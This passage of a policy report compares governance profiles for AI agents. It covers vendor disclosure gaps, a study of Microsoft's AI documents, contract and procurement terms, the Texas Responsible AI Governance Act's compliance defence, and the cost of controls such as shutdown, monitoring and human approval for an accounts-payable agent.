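| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 documented one; 4 documented none, although their agents act autonomously |
| Isolation from other systems | 9 documented it |

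Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, and 135 of the 240 safety entries for the 30 agents were blank. Enterprise platforms, the kind of product an accounts department would probably buy, had the largest gaps, with 66% of safety entries blank compared with 44% for chat products. Certificates for general security standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 were more common, and only five agents had no documented compliance standard. But a buyer can learn little from these certificates about whether an agent would make mistakes such as paying an invoice twice.

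Staufer and colleagues suggest that voluntary reporting is insufficient. Some vendors may share test results privately with customers, so blanks in the index don't prove that nobody ran the tests. Data collection for the index ended on 31 December 2025, before either profile came out, so it provides a baseline, and a later edition could show whether disclosure has improved.

### The Microsoft study

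Simons and colleagues come closest to measuring a company against the Berkeley profile. They adapted a framework for assessing how well a country could withstand harm from AI, and used it to assess how a company's decisions affect the society around it. They worked in four steps:

1. They grouped the profile's high-priority actions into indicators and added a few of their own. Of the 16 indicators, 13 have Berkeley actions attached.
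2. They searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords.
3. They read the matches and kept 142 excerpts that fitted an indicator.
4. They judged what the excerpts amounted to, such as a firm commitment, an aspiration or a duty passed on to customers.

They chose Microsoft partly because it publishes so much about AI governance. If the method found gaps there, it would probably find them elsewhere.

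| What the Berkeley profile recommends | What Microsoft's documents contain |
|---|---|
| Identity controls and least privilege | A unique identity for each agent, and a tool that finds agents with no accountable owner |
| Evaluation of an agent's capabilities | Tests of whether an agent calls tools accurately and keeps to its task |
| Risk tiers below stated "red lines" | Tiers up to "critical", but further review instead of a ban at the top |
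| Reports of incidents to public databases | A policy on disclosing security flaws, but little about incidents involving agents |
| No references to agents as "AI workers" or "AI employees" | References to "digital workers" and to agents that employees can "hire" |

Coverage was strongest for identity, evaluation and logging, and for security products, which Microsoft sells. It was weakest for red lines, emergency shutdown, compensation for people an agent has harmed, and incident disclosure. Simons and colleagues attribute this to commercial incentives, because promises in the weaker areas could cost the company money or invite blame. The explanation is plausible, but evidence from one company can't establish it.

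The number of excerpts is a poor guide to the strength of a commitment. Risk thresholds had the most keyword matches of any indicator, with 25, yet the researchers found no red line. They write that rapid intervention "was not discussed", but their table lists automated containment of security incidents and software that stops risky actions while an agent is running. The evidence better supports their narrower statement that the documents contain no commitment to emergency shutdown.

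The researchers didn't test whether a second team would classify the excerpts the same way. They also caution that a missing statement doesn't prove a missing practice, and that they couldn't verify whether Microsoft does what it describes. A company that bought a Microsoft agent could check some of this itself, for example by giving a test agent a forbidden task and timing how long it takes to stop.

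The study also can't show that the profile influenced Microsoft. Several of the documents date from 2025, before the profile existed. Where the documents agree with the profile, Microsoft and the Berkeley researchers may have drawn on the same security practices.

### Do the profiles reduce harm?

No study has yet compared incidents at organisations that do and don't follow an agent profile. Researchers have tested individual controls, such as checks on tool calls and better approval screens, with good results in some cases. But a company that adopts a whole profile may implement each control less carefully than an experimenter would, or overload its staff by using all of them at once.

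Simons and colleagues propose comparing their indicators with incident databases. *AI Security Priorities* likewise recommends research on whether organisations that score well in security assessments have fewer incidents. Such comparisons could easily mislead, because good monitoring finds more incidents. If one company has 20 incidents in a year and detects five, while another has ten and detects nine, the second will report nearly twice as many incidents despite having half as many.

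Serious incidents may also be too rare for a small study. If 5% of companies had one each year and using a profile cut that to 2.5%, researchers would need about 900 companies with the profile and 900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. A large company could get some evidence sooner by introducing the profile's controls in some offices before others. It should count losses that are discovered without the agent's monitoring, such as double payments that suppliers report.

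### How far other bodies agree

Governments and developers agree on much of the basic advice. Guidance from Singapore, China and the United States recommends least privilege for agents, and official bodies in all three countries are working on agent identity. Many frameworks also recommend human approval for consequential actions. Singapore's framework, for example, recommends checkpoints before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions.

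Companies can buy working products to follow the advice on permissions and identity, because these build on decades of ordinary computer security. Methods for managing groups of agents, or for checking every outside tool an agent relies on, are much less developed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers even single agents an unsolved problem, with little consensus on how to describe some failures or measure how often they occur. It still recommends that organisations start with existing guidance, including Singapore's framework and the guidance that CISA and the NSA issued with other countries' security agencies.

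Agreement among the documents is also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they draw on one another. *AI Security Priorities*, for instance, builds on NIST's framework and cites the Berkeley profile. Several bodies could therefore repeat the same untested recommendation.

That paper nevertheless calls for a new risk management framework for agents. Fourteen experts at a workshop rated the importance of possible security projects, and seven others estimated the effort each would take. Out of 68 projects, the framework came tenth for importance and fourth for cost-effectiveness. The paper wants a practical blueprint instead of a government compliance standard, and lists six elements it should have. The Berkeley and CSA proposals already contain something on each:

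| Element | Nearest match in the two proposals |
|---|---|
| Compatibility with standards that companies already use | Links to NIST's subcategories in both, though CSA's contain errors |
| Enforceable limits on autonomy | Berkeley's six levels and CSA's four tiers |
| Assessment of the whole course of a task | CSA's action-consequence mapping |
| Continuous monitoring, with a planned response | CSA's five signals and Berkeley's emergency shutdown |
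| A trail from each action to its authorisation | CSA's accountability register and monitoring of delegation |
| Controls that change with the agent's abilities | CSA's rules for moving an agent between tiers |

A longer list of controls would therefore add little. The proposal is more useful where it calls for one coherent framework and simulated environments for testing agents against it.

The ranking is the judgement of a small group of experts, and some of the paper's authors have a financial interest in its advice. One co-founded a company that develops oversight tools for agents, and three work for a firm that sells security assessments. The paper discloses these interests, and reviewers without them checked whether the evidence supported its recommendations.

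### Contracts and procurement

The Berkeley profile advises buyers to put voluntary recommendations in their contracts, which makes them binding on both companies. A promise to "follow the Berkeley profile" would be hard to enforce, though, because the profile leaves many choices to the reader. A contract for an accounts-payable agent could instead require the vendor to give every sub-agent separate credentials, repeat the release tests before each model update and hand over logs within 24 hours of an incident. The contract could cite the profile, with its date, to explain the purpose of each term.

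Vendors can also impose obligations on their customers. Simons and colleagues note that Microsoft's code of conduct for its enterprise AI services requires customers to implement human oversight and access controls. A company may therefore have contractual duties much like those in the profiles without having read either one. Before signing, it should check that the product lets it meet those duties. For example, a customer that must oversee an agent needs a product that can pause the agent before it makes a payment.

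Government purchasing requirements could also affect other customers, because a vendor that changes its product for a government may sell the same version to everyone. *AI Security Priorities* reports that US federal agencies have begun to develop procurement requirements tied to security assessments. It also warns that companies may optimise for whatever an auditor measures, and recommends that auditors test how controls work in practice as well as read the documents. An auditor could ask the company to stop its agent during the visit, which would reveal more than reading its shutdown policy.

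### The Texas defence

State law can give companies a reason to follow a voluntary framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits certain intentionally harmful uses of AI. It doesn't require companies to adopt NIST's guidance, but following it can help a company defend itself if it is accused of violating the Act.

Law firms describe the defence in different ways. Morgan Lewis' *Texas Joins the Emerging Landscape of State Level AI Governance* (2025) and Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* refer to substantial compliance with the AI RMF. DLA Piper (2025) quotes more specific statutory wording, which names the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework for AI systems". Haynes Boone's *Texas Responsible Artificial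 Intelligence Governance Act* also refers to the Generative AI Profile or comparable frameworks.

The Act probably covers agents. Its definition of an AI system is broad and extends beyond generative AI, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*. But the quoted defence doesn't name any profile for agents. A company could argue that the Berkeley profile counts as a recognised framework or as a way of applying the AI RMF. That would be harder to argue for CSA's document while it remains a draft. The safest course is to follow the Generative AI Profile for the legal defence and add an agent profile for the risks that the Generative AI Profile omits. If NIST revised the Generative AI Profile to cover agents, the words "most recent version" would bring the new guidance into the defence.

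The same passage ends with the words "an internal review process", which leaves it unclear whether compliance is enough by itself or whether the company must also have found the violation through its own review. A cautious company would keep records of both its compliance and its reviews.

The defence also applies only in cases brought by the state attorney general, who alone can enforce the Act. Morgan Lewis explains that the law presumes a company used reasonable care, though the attorney general can rebut this. A company has 60 days to correct an alleged violation before it faces penalties of $10,000 to $200,000, or up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues. An accidental double payment is unlikely to violate the Act, which is aimed at intentional harm. A supplier's lawsuit over money that an agent had misdirected would depend on the contract and other law.

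State laws may also change under federal pressure. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge some state AI laws, including those that require bias testing. Best Lawyers, a legal directory, considers the Texas law less exposed to challenge because it bans certain conduct and doesn't prescribe how companies manage AI.

### What the controls cost

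Agents take more resources to manage than general-purpose AI, according to the Berkeley paper, and this matters most to small firms. PPC Land reports that assessors need substantial expertise and access to information about the system, and that many of the tests they need don't exist yet. A small company may have no security specialist and no way to examine the vendor's model.

Much of the cost doesn't depend on how much work the agent does. Suppose setting up the accounts-payable agent's permissions, tests and monitoring takes $15,000 of specialist time. In the first year, that comes to $1.20 per invoice for a company with 50 invoices a day, or 12,500 a year, and $12 per invoice for a company with five a day. If a clerk can process an invoice for $4, the smaller company would save only $5,000 a year even if the agent ran for free, so it would need three years to recover the set-up cost.

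The cost of human review rises more closely with the workload. At $40 an hour, the clerk's 42 minutes a day on approvals and the evening check would cost about $7,000 a year, or 56 cents per invoice. These prices are illustrative, but with costs on this scale a small firm should first look for ways to need fewer controls. For example, it could let the agent read invoices and draft payments while a person sends the money through the bank as before. The agent would then hold no bank credentials that could be stolen and make no payments that might need to be recalled. Someone would still have to check its drafts against the original invoices.

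CSA's draft recommends a rollout in four phases, which spreads the cost over time. Phasing is safe only if the agent's authority grows no faster than the controls. A company shouldn't let its agent send payments in the first phase and leave shutdown until the last. For accounts payable, a sensible order would be:

1. Name an owner, list the agent's tools and restrict its credentials. The agent only drafts payments.
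2. Test it on past invoices and hostile ones, and rehearse a shutdown.
3. Allow small payments to approved suppliers, with monitoring and an evening check.
4. Raise the limits or add sub-agents only after repeating the tests.

A small firm may decide to stay at the first step, where most of the work is a few days of configuration and the bank provides some of the protection.

Vendors can do some of the remaining work more cheaply, because one set of tests can serve thousands of customers. Staufer and colleagues find that platforms for building agents generally offer safeguards as optional modules and leave customers to configure them. A large customer can negotiate for more, but a small one usually has to accept the standard terms. A small customer can still choose a vendor that publishes its test results, switches on payment limits by default and lets customers stop one agent without shutting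 down the others.
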